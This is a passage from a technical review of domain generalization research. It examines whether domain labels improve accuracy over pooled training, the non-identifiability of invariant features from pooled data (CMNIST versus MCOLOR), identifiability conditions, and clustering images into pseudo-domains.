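Researchers continue to report gains from methods that compare domains. In *Unlearning During Training*, an ICLR paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an add-on module for existing methods. After each pass through the data, the module searches for training examples that make the model more complex without helping it generalize, and parts of the network that respond differently across domains. It then takes gradient steps to remove domain-specific features. Zhao and colleagues tested the module with fifteen methods on seven benchmarks and report average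 gains of up to 3.0%.

These gains are measured against the same method without the module, not against pooled training. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports DomainBed averages of 60.9% for group DRO and 63.3% for pooled training over the five datasets in the table above. Adding three points to group DRO would put it only 0.6 points ahead of pooling. "Up to" also means that other methods gained less. The module may well be useful, but the headline figure does not measure how much domain labels improve accuracy over pooled training.

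### Recorded, inferred and no domains

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) compared pooled training, CORAL with the recorded domains, and CORAL with domains that the XRM algorithm inferred. XRM uses the mistakes of two networks to divide the training data into two environments. It also divides the validation data, so CORAL with inferred domains used no recorded domain labels in training or tuning. The last column shows the simple mean of the five accuracies.

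| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 77.97 | 83.35 | 65.47 | 47.02 | 31.69 | 61.10 |
| CORAL, recorded domains | 77.87 | 84.99 | 67.74 | 48.51 | 41.97 | 64.22 |
| CORAL, inferred domains | 77.66 | 83.81 | 67.01 | 49.60 | 35.87 | 62.79 |

At face value, CORAL with recorded domains averages 3.1 points higher than pooled training, and CORAL with domains inferred by XRM keeps 1.7 of those points. But two thirds of the 3.1 points come from DomainNet, and the pooled-training figure for that dataset looks wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues report 31.69%, whereas DomainBed's first release reported 41.2% and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* later gave 40.9%. Their DomainNet result for CORAL with recorded domains, however, is almost the same as DomainBed's 41.8%. If 41.2% replaces 31.69%,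 the average advantage of CORAL with recorded domains shrinks to 1.2 points, and pooled training (63.0%) comes out slightly ahead of CORAL with inferred domains (62.8%).

Pezeshki and colleagues do not explain the low figure. Batch size may be the cause.

 

The experiments used DomainBed's code, which takes a fixed-size batch from every training domain at each step. Pooled training merged the domains into one. If the batch size stayed the same, pooled training on DomainNet used one batch per step, CORAL with inferred domains used two, and CORAL with recorded domains used five. Accuracy rises in the same order. Training on too few images would also reduce accuracy most on DomainNet, which has over 20 times as many images as any of the other four datasets. Running pooled training with a batch five times as large would show whether batch size is the cause. If it is, the 35.87% for inferred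 domains is also too low, and the corrected comparison is unfair to XRM.

Because of the same feature of the code, DomainBed's own pooled baseline makes some use of domain labels, since it gives every domain equal weight, as the pooled training of Zhu and colleagues does.

Without DomainNet, CORAL's average advantage is 1.3 points with recorded domains and 1.1 points with inferred ones. The 1.3-point figure is close to the 1.4 points in DomainBed's repository. A little over one point is therefore a reasonable estimate of what CORAL gains from domain labels on these four datasets.

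Pezeshki and colleagues also tried CORAL with random environments on PACS. Accuracy on the worst domain was 71.60%, compared with 77.70% with recorded domains, 77.30% with inferred domains and 72.55% for pooled training. As in the experiments with shuffled labels, the gain depended on which images were grouped together. However, pooled training in the first DomainBed release scored 78.0% on its worst PACS domain, higher than all four results, so CORAL might have shown no gain over a baseline that strong.

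### Reviews, annotators and a retailer

WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) is a collection of datasets from practical applications, including tumour slides from several hospitals, wildlife camera pictures and satellite images. Zhu and colleagues list it among the benchmarks on which researchers have found pooling hard to beat. They also quote its public leaderboard for Amazon reviews. The task is to predict a review's star rating, and each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people.

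Pooled training predicts 72.0% of the ratings correctly, CORAL 71.1%, IRM 70.3% and group DRO 70.0%. WILDS also ranks methods by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, where only a tenth of reviewers get less accurate predictions. Pooled training (54.2%) is again ahead of group DRO (53.3%), CORAL (52.9%) and IRM (52.4%), even though this measure should favour methods designed for robustness. Those gaps are not much larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.8 points. A fourth method, LISA, scores slightly higher than pooled training, at 54.7%.

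The results are similar for the sentiment data whose annotators disagree. The training set has 59,235 sentences and 1,481 annotators, each treated as a domain. Pooled training, which ignores the domain labels, scores 49.1%. Group DRO, CORAL and IRM use the correct labels but do no better, scoring 49.1%, 48.4% and 48.1% respectively.

The online retailer that Duan and colleagues describe had a different problem, because it trained its model on customers who first bought between January and September 2012, before its "buy one, get two free" campaign began in October. No earlier offer had exceeded a 20% discount. Switching from a neural network to XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did not help, and XGBoost's score fell from 0.736 to 0.686. The company could have divided those nine months into domains in any way, but none would have contained customers from after the campaign began,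 so domain labels could not have revealed the change.

### Rare groups

Domain labels add the most accuracy under subpopulation shift. Pezeshki and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy with and without group labels, averaging over ten runs. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. In the third column, group DRO has only class labels, so it treats each class as a group.

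| Dataset | Pooled, no group labels | Pooled, group labels for model selection only | Group DRO, class labels only | Group DRO, group labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

Group labels raise worst-group accuracy by 20 points on Waterbirds and by 34 on CelebA, although class labels alone account for 14 of the 34. On CelebA, average accuracy is lower with group DRO (93.1%) than with pooled training (95.5%).

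On CivilComments, the entire gain from group labels comes from using them for model selection. Pooled training, which ignores the groups, does as well as group DRO when its settings and stopping point are chosen using group labels. MultiNLI is probably similar, since the remaining gap of 1.4 points is small next to group DRO's standard deviation of 4.8. A paper could accurately describe the second column as training without group labels, but readers would then overestimate what a team with no group labels at all can achieve.

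Colored MNIST shows that correct domain labels can also fail to help. Colour agrees with the class for 80% of digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% at test time. Group DRO forms a group from each combination of class and environment, so colour predicts the class well in every group. A classifier that relies on colour therefore has no group with a high loss, and Group DRO's objective does not favour shape. In Waterbirds, by contrast, landbirds over water are a separate group, and a classifier that relies on the background misclassifies them.

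### When labels should matter

The bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for posterior drift is a special case of a more general one. Let $f^*_{\text{pool}}(x)$ and $f^*_{\text{DI}}(x,m)$ be the best classifiers without and with metadata $m$ about the domain, and let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the gap in probability between the two most likely labels for a given input and its metadata. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*_{\text{pool}}\neq f^*_{\text{DI}}\}\big]\;\le\;R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{DI}}\;\le\;\Pr\big(f^*_{\text{pool}}\neq f^*_{\text{DI}}\big).$$

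The upper bound is how often the two classifiers disagree. The lower bound weights each disagreement by how clear the right answer is. If the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs and this weight is always 0.4, the metadata lower the error by between 8 and 20 percentage points.

The theory also helps to explain the results for reviewers and annotators. CORAL, IRM and group DRO use domain labels in training but predict from the input alone, so their average error over possible domains cannot be lower than $R^*_{\text{pool}}$. Pooled training approaches the same limit as the number of domains and examples grows. With more than a thousand reviewers, it may already be close, in which case labels can improve accuracy only slightly. Three image styles or five hospitals are a much poorer sample of the possible domains, so labels could in principle help more there.

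Zhu and colleagues' domain-informed ERM, which gives the model metadata as an extra input, is not bound by $R^*_{\text{pool}}$. On Amazon reviews, with 20 other reviews by the same person as the extra input, accuracy at the 10th percentile rises from 55.1% to 56.4%, with an uncertainty of 0.8 points on each figure. The gain is modest, but methods that use labels only in training do not raise accuracy at all.

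On PACS, the theory predicts no gain for a sufficiently flexible model, but a more limited one can still benefit because the metadata may let it express a rule it could not express from the image alone. Zhu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on top of frozen pretrained networks. Adding a description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with the small version of DINOv2 and from 96.1% to 96.3% with the large version. With DINOv3, the gain was 1.6 points for the small version and 0.8 points for the large one. As predicted, the gain was smaller for the larger networks, though it did not disappear for the large DINOv3.

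Domain labels used only in training can help when the spurious correlation differs enough between training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests this on Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and class label is +90%, +80% or −90%, depending on the domain. The baseline methods do well in the two positive domains and badly in the negative one. Accuracy in the worst domain stays far below the others when a training domain with a correlation of +70% is added, but comes much closer to them when the added domain has a correlation of −80%. That domain also weakens the correlation in the pooled data, so some of the improvement would probably occur without domain labels.

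### Conditions that the methods neglect

Methods that use domain labels may also perform poorly because their penalties can make the model worse, according to Vuong and colleagues. They assume that causal features determine the class label in the same way in every domain, while other features only correlate with it. They also assume that each training domain has unlimited data and that every value of the causal features occurs in at least one training domain. The goal is a classifier that is optimal in every domain, including new ones.

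Such a classifier must be optimal in every training domain, so this is a necessary condition. It becomes sufficient in combination with any one of three others:

- the model's features depend only on the causal features;
- the training domains contain every combination of causal and other features;
- the classifier remains optimal under every transformation of the images that leaves the causal features unchanged.

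Alignment methods aim for the first of these, and augmentation methods aim for the third. With only a few training domains, nobody can check whether a model has achieved them.

There is a further necessary condition. Let $\phi_c(X)$ be the causal information in an image. The model's features $\phi(X)$ must preserve all of it:

$$I\big(\phi(X);\phi_c(X)\big)=I\big(X;\phi_c(X)\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose that a purple tint happened to identify every tumour in all five hospitals. A network that kept the tint and discarded the cell nuclei would be optimal in training, but no classifier on top of its features could work in a hospital without the tint.

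Pooled training needs no domain labels to meet the requirement of being optimal in every training domain. If $R_d^*$ is the lowest possible loss in domain $d$, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}R_d(f)\;\ge\;\frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}R_d^*,$$

with equality only if $f$ is optimal in each domain. Whenever such a classifier exists, minimizing the pooled loss finds one. An alignment penalty can then pull the model away from it, as in the example of two hospitals with different tumour rates.

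Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles do well because they encourage features that preserve the causal information. They also propose an alignment method that does not violate the necessary conditions, and report that it performed best in all their experiments. Their argument fits the DomainBed results, but it assumes unlimited data, which is a strong assumption for datasets such as Hong and Liu's 82 prostate scans.

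### What the benchmarks can detect

The near-tie between pooling and label-using methods may also reflect the choice of test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that in many popular benchmarks, spurious correlations do not change in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes one kind of change that would make a test reliable, in which the non-causal correlations reverse or weaken enough.

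Removing a correlation from the model raises measured accuracy only if the correlation is sufficiently weaker in the test domain. Suppose the tint agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, and abnormal nuclei agree with it in 75% of images at every hospital. If the tint agrees in 78% of images from the sixth hospital, a classifier that uses only the tint is still more accurate there than one that uses only the nuclei, so removing the tint correlation would lower measured accuracy even though the correlation has weakened. If the tint agrees in only 60% of those images, the nuclei classifier is 15 points more accurate.

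Researchers can therefore check a benchmark by training many models and comparing each one's accuracy on the training domains with its accuracy on the new domain. In the example with 78% agreement, the model that is more accurate in training is also more accurate in the new hospital, but at 60% agreement it is less accurate there. Researchers use "accuracy on the line" to mean a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. The ICLR version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* shows that this relation disappears when a benchmark meets the conditions for revealing reliance on spurious features. The paper's audit still finds the relation in most leading datasets, and it recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build future benchmarks.

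A positive relation can also hide failures within the test set. If the sixth hospital has two scanners, and the tint agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images from one and 61% from the other, the average over equal numbers of images is again 78%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search for parts of a test set where models with higher accuracy in training do worse. The search found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test images. A search like this tends to find something, so the size of the subsets is more persuasive than their existence. It also helps that the images in a subset share recognizable content.

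This evidence doesn't prove that domain labels would help on a better benchmark, or show how common harmful reversals are in practice. If most new hospitals resemble the 78% case, the existing benchmarks are a poor test of robustness to spurious correlations but a fairly good guide to deployment, and losing the partition lowers accuracy by about a point. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance, and points to critical applications where models need more protection against spurious correlations.

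Group labels raised accuracy by 20 points in the worst group of Waterbirds, a rare group in which the background of every picture is typical of the wrong class.

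## Why pooled data cannot identify the stable features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify the invariant features, however many examples a team has. Two different processes can generate exactly the same pooled data even though different features are invariant in each. A team that has lost its domain labels therefore cannot work out from the pooled data alone which features to use for a classifier that relies only on invariant ones.

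### Two datasets with the same pooled table

The example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features. In the version with images, $X_1$ is the shape of a handwritten digit and $X_2$ is its colour. Over the pooled data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Given the label, the two agreements are independent, so both features agree with it with probability $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$. The probabilities of the other three combinations of agreement and disagreement follow in the same way.

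In Colored MNIST (CMNIST), shape is the invariant feature because it agrees with the label with probability 0.75 in both training environments. Colour depends on the label and agrees with it in 80% of images from environment 1 and 90% from environment 2.

Lin and colleagues built another dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the invariant feature. Colour matches the label in 85% of images in both environments, while shape matches it in 80% of images in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. The table gives the probability of each combination, assuming the environments are the same size.

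| Agrees with the label | CMNIST, env. 1 | CMNIST, env. 2 | MCOLOR, env. 1 | MCOLOR, env. 2 | Pooled, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The two CMNIST columns average to the pooled column, and so do the two MCOLOR columns, so someone who has only the pooled column cannot know which dataset it came from. Collecting more images doesn't help, because it only gives better estimates of the same four probabilities. Holding back part of the pooled data for validation doesn't help either, because any classifier that uses these two features has the same expected accuracy on both datasets.

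The choice between colour and shape matters as soon as the spurious feature's relationship to the label changes. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of images from a new domain. A classifier that uses colour is then right 10% of the time on CMNIST and 85% on MCOLOR. One that uses shape is right 75% of the time on CMNIST and 10% on MCOLOR.

With the partition, we can identify the stable feature by comparing how often each feature agrees with the label in each environment. In CMNIST, shape is stable because it agrees with the label in $0.600+0.150=0.75$ of environment 1 and $0.675+0.075=0.75$ of environment 2, while colour's agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.90. In MCOLOR, colour is stable because its agreement stays at 0.85, while shape's falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

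As with the purple tint and the cell nuclei, IRM's penalty is positive for the feature whose agreement with the label changes across domains (colour in CMNIST, shape in MCOLOR) and zero for the other.

### The theorem and its proof

Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as its invariant features, $X_v$, because the probability of the label given its causes stays the same under any intervention on other variables. The remaining features, $X_s$, are spurious. Theorem 1 states that for any pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ of this kind, there is another process with invariant features $X_v'$ and spurious features $X_s'$ such that

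$$X_v'\neq X_v,\qquad X_v'\cap X_s\neq\emptyset,\qquad P'(X,Y)=P(X,Y).$$

Two processes can produce the same pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ even though a feature that is spurious in one is invariant in the other. A procedure whose only input is $P(X,Y)$ gives the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order:

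$$P(X_v)\,P(Y\mid X_v)\,P(X_s\mid Y,X_v)\;=\;P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

The left side describes a process in which $X_v$ comes first and determines the label up to some noise. On the right, $X_s$ comes first. To show that the right side is also a possible process, Lin and colleagues construct it. They draw $X_s$, then a random number $\eta$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and set

$$Y=F^{-1}_{Y\mid X_s}(\eta),$$

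where $F_{Y\mid X_s}(y)$ is the probability that the label is at most $y$ given $X_s$. For a digit with colour 1, this rule gives label 0 if $\eta$ is at most 0.15 and label 1 otherwise, so the label follows the colour 85% of the time, as in MCOLOR. Another random number generates $X_v$ from $Y$ and $X_s$ in the same way. If there are several invariant features, the proof moves only one of them to the spurious side and keeps the rest.

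This construction reproduces the pooled distribution but does not divide it into environments. Environments are easy to add by splitting the conditional distribution of the new spurious feature into two different distributions that average to it. MCOLOR does this by splitting the 75% agreement for shape into 80% and 70%.

Lin and colleagues compare the result to a problem in causal discovery, the attempt to infer causes from data. A correlation between two variables is usually compatible with either one causing the other, and determining the direction requires an experiment or an assumption.

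### The experiment on CMNIST and MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and tested them on a domain where the spurious feature agrees with the label in 10% of images. EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), uses a reference classifier to infer environments and then applies an invariant learning method such as IRM. LfF (learning from failure) gives more weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong. The last row shows pooled training on images reduced to the invariant feature, which is about the best any method could do.

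| Method | Uses the partition | CMNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Invariant feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

IRM is the only method that does well on both datasets. Pooled training reached almost the same training accuracy on each (86.4% and 86.3%), presumably because it learned nearly the same classifier, which relies mostly on colour. Pooled training succeeds on MCOLOR only because the more predictive feature happens to be the invariant one.

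On CMNIST, EIIL beats pooled training by 52.7 points and matches IRM, which uses domain labels, within the margin of error. But averaged over both datasets, EIIL scores 42.5%, compared with 47.3% for pooled training and 75.6% for IRM. Results on CMNIST alone, a standard test for these methods, are therefore weak evidence that a method can do without domain labels.

The pooled table helps explain why EIIL fails on MCOLOR. If the images are divided by whether colour agrees with the label, colour agrees in all images of one group and none of the other, while shape agrees in 75% of both, so shape looks invariant. If they are divided by whether shape agrees with the label, colour looks invariant, because it agrees in 85% of both groups. Nothing in the table favours one division over the other. EIIL's choice depends on the reference classifier, and a classifier trained on either dataset relies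 mainly on colour, so EIIL treats colour as spurious in both.

### The same problem in graphs

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. In the simplest case, a graph is assembled from two pieces, one with an invariant relation to the label and one with a spurious relation. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the invariant piece disagrees with the label, and $\beta_e$ the same probability for the spurious piece in environment $e$. Mixing two environments with $(\alpha,\beta_e)$ equal to $(0.2,0.1)$ and $(0.2,0.3)$ in equal proportions gives $(0.2,0.2)$. Swapping the two pieces then leaves the data distribution unchanged, so no algorithm can identify the invariant piece from the mixed data.

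Generating artificial environments doesn't solve the problem. Some methods split each training graph into a piece classified as invariant and a piece classified as spurious, then recombine pieces from different graphs. Each new graph gets the label of the graph that supplied its supposedly invariant piece. If the classification is backwards, data with $(\alpha,\beta)=(0.25,0.15)$ become data with $(0.5,0.15)$. The truly invariant piece then agrees with the label only by chance, while the spurious correlation is as strong as before.

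Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that they consider the minimum for learning invariance from graphs without environment labels:

- Variation sufficiency: the relation of every spurious piece to the label changes between at least two training environments, while that of the invariant piece does not.
- Variation consistency: the invariant and spurious pieces are never equally informative about the label, and the same one is stronger in every environment.

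They say that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. It does exclude their own example, where the spurious piece is stronger in one environment and weaker in the other, but not the pair CMNIST and MCOLOR. In CMNIST, the spurious feature is stronger than the stable feature in both environments (0.80 and 0.90 against 0.75), and in MCOLOR it is weaker in both (0.80 and 0.70 against 0.85). Both datasets satisfy both assumptions, yet their pooled tables are identical.

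GALA's guarantee must therefore depend on a further condition. The method trains an assistant model on the pooled data, separates the graphs that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the piece whose relation to the label is the same in both sets. The theorem also requires that the spurious pieces in the two sets share no information once the label is known. If the theorem is correct, this condition must fail for graph versions of either CMNIST or MCOLOR, and we cannot tell which from the pooled data.

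GALA nevertheless did well in experiments. On artificial graphs where the invariant piece had strength 0.7 and the spurious piece 0.9, it reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for pooled training. With the invariant piece at 0.8 and the spurious piece at 0.6, it reached 84.3%, compared with 77.3%. Most methods did not do well in both settings. However, none of the four artificial datasets was a copy of another with the roles of the pieces exchanged, so GALA was never tested on a pair like CMNIST and MCOLOR.

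Chen and colleagues also lowered the strength of the spurious feature by up to 0.2 in the validation set to make model selection easier. Comparing that set with the training data can reveal which feature is unstable, much as a second labelled domain would.

### How much known environments must differ

A partition is useful only if the environments differ in the right ways. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied this for known environments in a linear model with normally distributed data. An input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant and $d-k$ are spurious. The label is a linear function of the invariant part plus noise, and the spurious part in environment $e$ is

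$$X_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}\,Y+\text{noise}.$$

The vector $\mu^{(e)}$ describes how strongly each spurious feature follows the label. If this vector is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. Shuffling the domain labels creates this problem because it makes the vector the same in every domain.

Differences in $\mu$ may still not be enough. Suppose the spurious features in the tissue images are tint and blur, with $\mu=(1,1)$ in one hospital and $(2,3)$ in another. Each feature alone is unstable, but twice the tint minus the blur has strength $2\cdot1-1=1$ in the first hospital and $2\cdot2-3=1$ in the second, so this combination looks invariant. A third hospital with $\mu=(2,1)$ would show that it isn't, because its strength there is 3.

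The general condition uses the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}.$$

If $\mathcal F$ has rank $d-k$, the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, and the invariant part is identifiable except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. The rank is at most the number of environments minus one, so reaching $d-k$ requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. With data from five hospitals, this is possible only if there are at most four spurious dimensions.

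The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhou, Li and colleagues' artificial data had by default 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and only 4 environments, far fewer than the 17 the condition requires. When they increased the differences between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 on their scale, the share of correctly identified features rose from 20%, the same as random guessing, to 100%. The task was easier than the general one because each feature was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious, so an algorithm did not have to consider combinations of features like tint and blur.

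Other kinds of difference can also reduce the number of environments needed. An algorithm in *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) needs only two, provided that the spurious features have different covariances in them. For examples of one class, it subtracts the covariance matrix in one environment from the covariance matrix in the other. The invariant features cancel, and the difference reveals all the spurious directions, which the algorithm then removes from the data. Two environments can be enough because the difference between two matrices can reveal many directions, whereas the difference between two vectors $\mu$ reveals only one. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and the subtraction is impossible after pooling because only one covariance matrix is left for the class.

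Even when the environments cover all spurious directions, small differences between them are expensive. Let $|\mathcal E|$ be the number of environments and $\gamma$ the size of the differences. Under further conditions, including that the differences are large in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}.$$

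Halving the differences thus quadruples the data requirement, whereas halving the number of environments only doubles it.

The evidence from real images is less clear. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with identical environments to 84% with very different ones, but pooled training also improved, from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead was therefore about the same in both cases (7 and 8 points). The theory does not explain a lead when the environments are identical, so part of IRM's advantage probably came from something else.

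Zhou, Li and colleagues also found that identifying the invariant part can be possible in principle but too slow in practice. Assuming a related search problem is hard, which is unproven, there are cases with just two environments where exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data but no reasonably fast algorithm does. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often real datasets resemble them.

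### What the theorem leaves possible

Theorem 1 concerns identifying the invariant features from inputs and labels alone. It does not imply that a classifier trained on pooled data will fail in a new domain. Under covariate shift, for example, the probability of the label given the whole input is the same in every domain. If domain $e$ makes up a share $\pi_e$ of the pooled data and has input distribution $P_e(x)$, then

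$$P_{\text{pool}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_e \pi_e P_e(x)\,P(y\mid x)}{\sum_e \pi_e P_e(x)}=P(y\mid x).$$

Pooling does not change the rule, and a flexible model with enough data can learn it without information about which features are causes. But it can learn the rule only for the kinds of input that occur in training. If the sixth hospital's images are blurrier than any in the training set, the model has to extrapolate and may do so badly.

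CMNIST does not meet this condition. When shape and colour disagree, the label matches the colour in 57% of cases in environment 1 and 75% in environment 2. The probability of the label given the whole input therefore differs between environments, and the pooled data give only an average of the two.

A model that uses only invariant features is not always the best. In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023) consider a target $y=x_1+c\,x_2+\varepsilon$, where $c$ is $+1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause $y$, but only $x_1$ has a stable effect, so IRM discards $x_2$. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ all have variance 1, predicting from $x_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, while a model that knows $c$ and uses both causes has an error of 1. Choraria and colleagues therefore apply IRM separately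 to groups of similar environments. In a simplified setting where every input is a cause, they expect pooled training to beat both IRM and their own method.

A method can still succeed on pooled data, consistent with the theorem, when an added assumption happens to be true. EIIL's 67.2% on CMNIST is such a success, and the method would be useful to a team with good reason to think its data resembled CMNIST. The theorem does not establish how often real data resemble CMNIST rather than MCOLOR, which is an empirical question.

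### Assumptions that replace the partition

Every substitute for the domain partition needs such an assumption. Lin and colleagues describe the assumptions behind several earlier methods and argue that researchers should state them more openly.

- EIIL, LfF and a related method called JTT (Just Train Twice) assume that the initial model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature.
- HRM (heterogeneous risk minimization), which alternates between clustering the data and learning invariant features, assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters than causal features do.
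- ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an auxiliary variable such as time or location. It assumes that this variable adds no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and that the relation of every spurious feature to the label varies with it.
- TIVA, by Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, builds a partition from attributes of the input that are independent of the label. Image brightness might serve if it differs between scanners but has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The example with shape and colour contains no such attribute, because both features are related to the label.

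Another experiment by Lin and colleagues illustrates how much EIIL depends on its assumption. In artificial data, the invariant feature determined the label with 90% reliability, while the spurious feature's average reliability ranged from about 85% to 95%. At 95%, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 23.4% under pooled training to 53.8%. At 90%, the improvement was only 4.7 points. At 85%, where the spurious feature was weaker than the invariant one, EIIL lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%.

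A team with pooled data can find that one feature is 90% reliable and another 85%, but it cannot tell from the data which of them is spurious. To decide whether EIIL is likely to help or harm, the team needs outside knowledge, such as a pathologist's judgement that abnormal nuclei indicate cancer and a purple tint does not.

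## Recovering domains by clustering

If every scanner and staining procedure leaves a visible mark, slides from the same hospital resemble each other, and an algorithm may be able to group them even when the hospital names have been lost. Clustering methods for domain generalization compute features that depend more on an image's domain than on its class, cluster the images by these features, and use the clusters as pseudo-domains in place of recorded domains.

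The clustering algorithm is usually k-means. Given a feature vector $z_i$ for each image, it looks for $K$ centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \min_k \lVert z_i-c_k\rVert^2$$

and puts each image in the cluster of its nearest centre. Since pooled data alone cannot identify the stable features, clustering helps only if some added assumption is true. Here the assumption is usually that domains differ in style and classes do not.

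### Why clusters tend to follow the class

A network trained to recognize tumours produces features that separate tumours from healthy tissue, and k-means finds whatever separation is largest. Suppose one feature is $+2$ for tumours and $-2$ for healthy tissue, another is $+1$ for one scanner and $-1$ for the other, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting the images by diagnosis leaves a mean squared distance of 1 to the cluster centres, while splitting them by scanner leaves 4, so k-means with $K=2$ splits them by diagnosis. Adversarial training on these clusters would remove the features that distinguish tumours, as with the labels for oncology and general medicine.

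One remedy is to delete the directions in which the features vary most before clustering. In the example, this removes the diagnosis and leaves the scanner, but only because the diagnosis causes the larger difference. If the scanner feature were $\pm3$, the same step would remove the scanner instead. If one hospital supplied most of the tumours, the direction of greatest variation would mix the two. Other remedies use features from early layers of the network, which respond more to colour and texture than to objects, or train the features so that a classifier cannot predict the class from them.

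### Style statistics and adversarial training

Matsuura and Harada cluster images by statistics from the early layers. A layer of an image network produces a set of channels, each a grid of $H\times W$ numbers that records how strongly some pattern is present at each position. For channel $c$, they compute the mean and standard deviation over the grid,

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}x_{chw},\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x_{chw}-\mu_c)^2+\epsilon},$$

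where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. These averages discard the position of each pattern. A channel that responds to purple has a high mean on a purple-tinted slide, whatever the slide shows. Researchers use the same statistics in style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a given painting.

Training repeats the following steps in every epoch, that is, every pass through the data.

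1. Compute the statistics of every training image from two early layers and compress them to 256 numbers.
2. Cluster the images with k-means.
3. Renumber the clusters so that as many images as possible keep their label from the previous epoch. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so without this step clusters 1 and 2 might swap names, and the discriminator would have to start again.
4. Train the network to classify the images while a discriminator tries to predict the cluster from the features, as in DANN.

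An extra loss term rewards confident class predictions, because adversarial training tends to move features close to the boundaries between classes. The discriminator's loss also gives images in small clusters more weight, so that the discriminator cannot do well by always predicting the largest cluster.

On PACS, with a ResNet-18 network, the method scores 81.83% with two clusters, 80.87% with three and 81.26% with four, compared with 78.70% for pooled training. Each figure is an average over the four held-out styles and five runs. More than half of the gain with two clusters comes from sketches, where accuracy rises from 65.24% to 72.29%. Accuracy on photos falls slightly, from 96.21% to 96.09%. Matsuura and Harada give no rule for choosing the number of clusters in advance, so the gain is better described as a range of 2.2 to 3.1 points.

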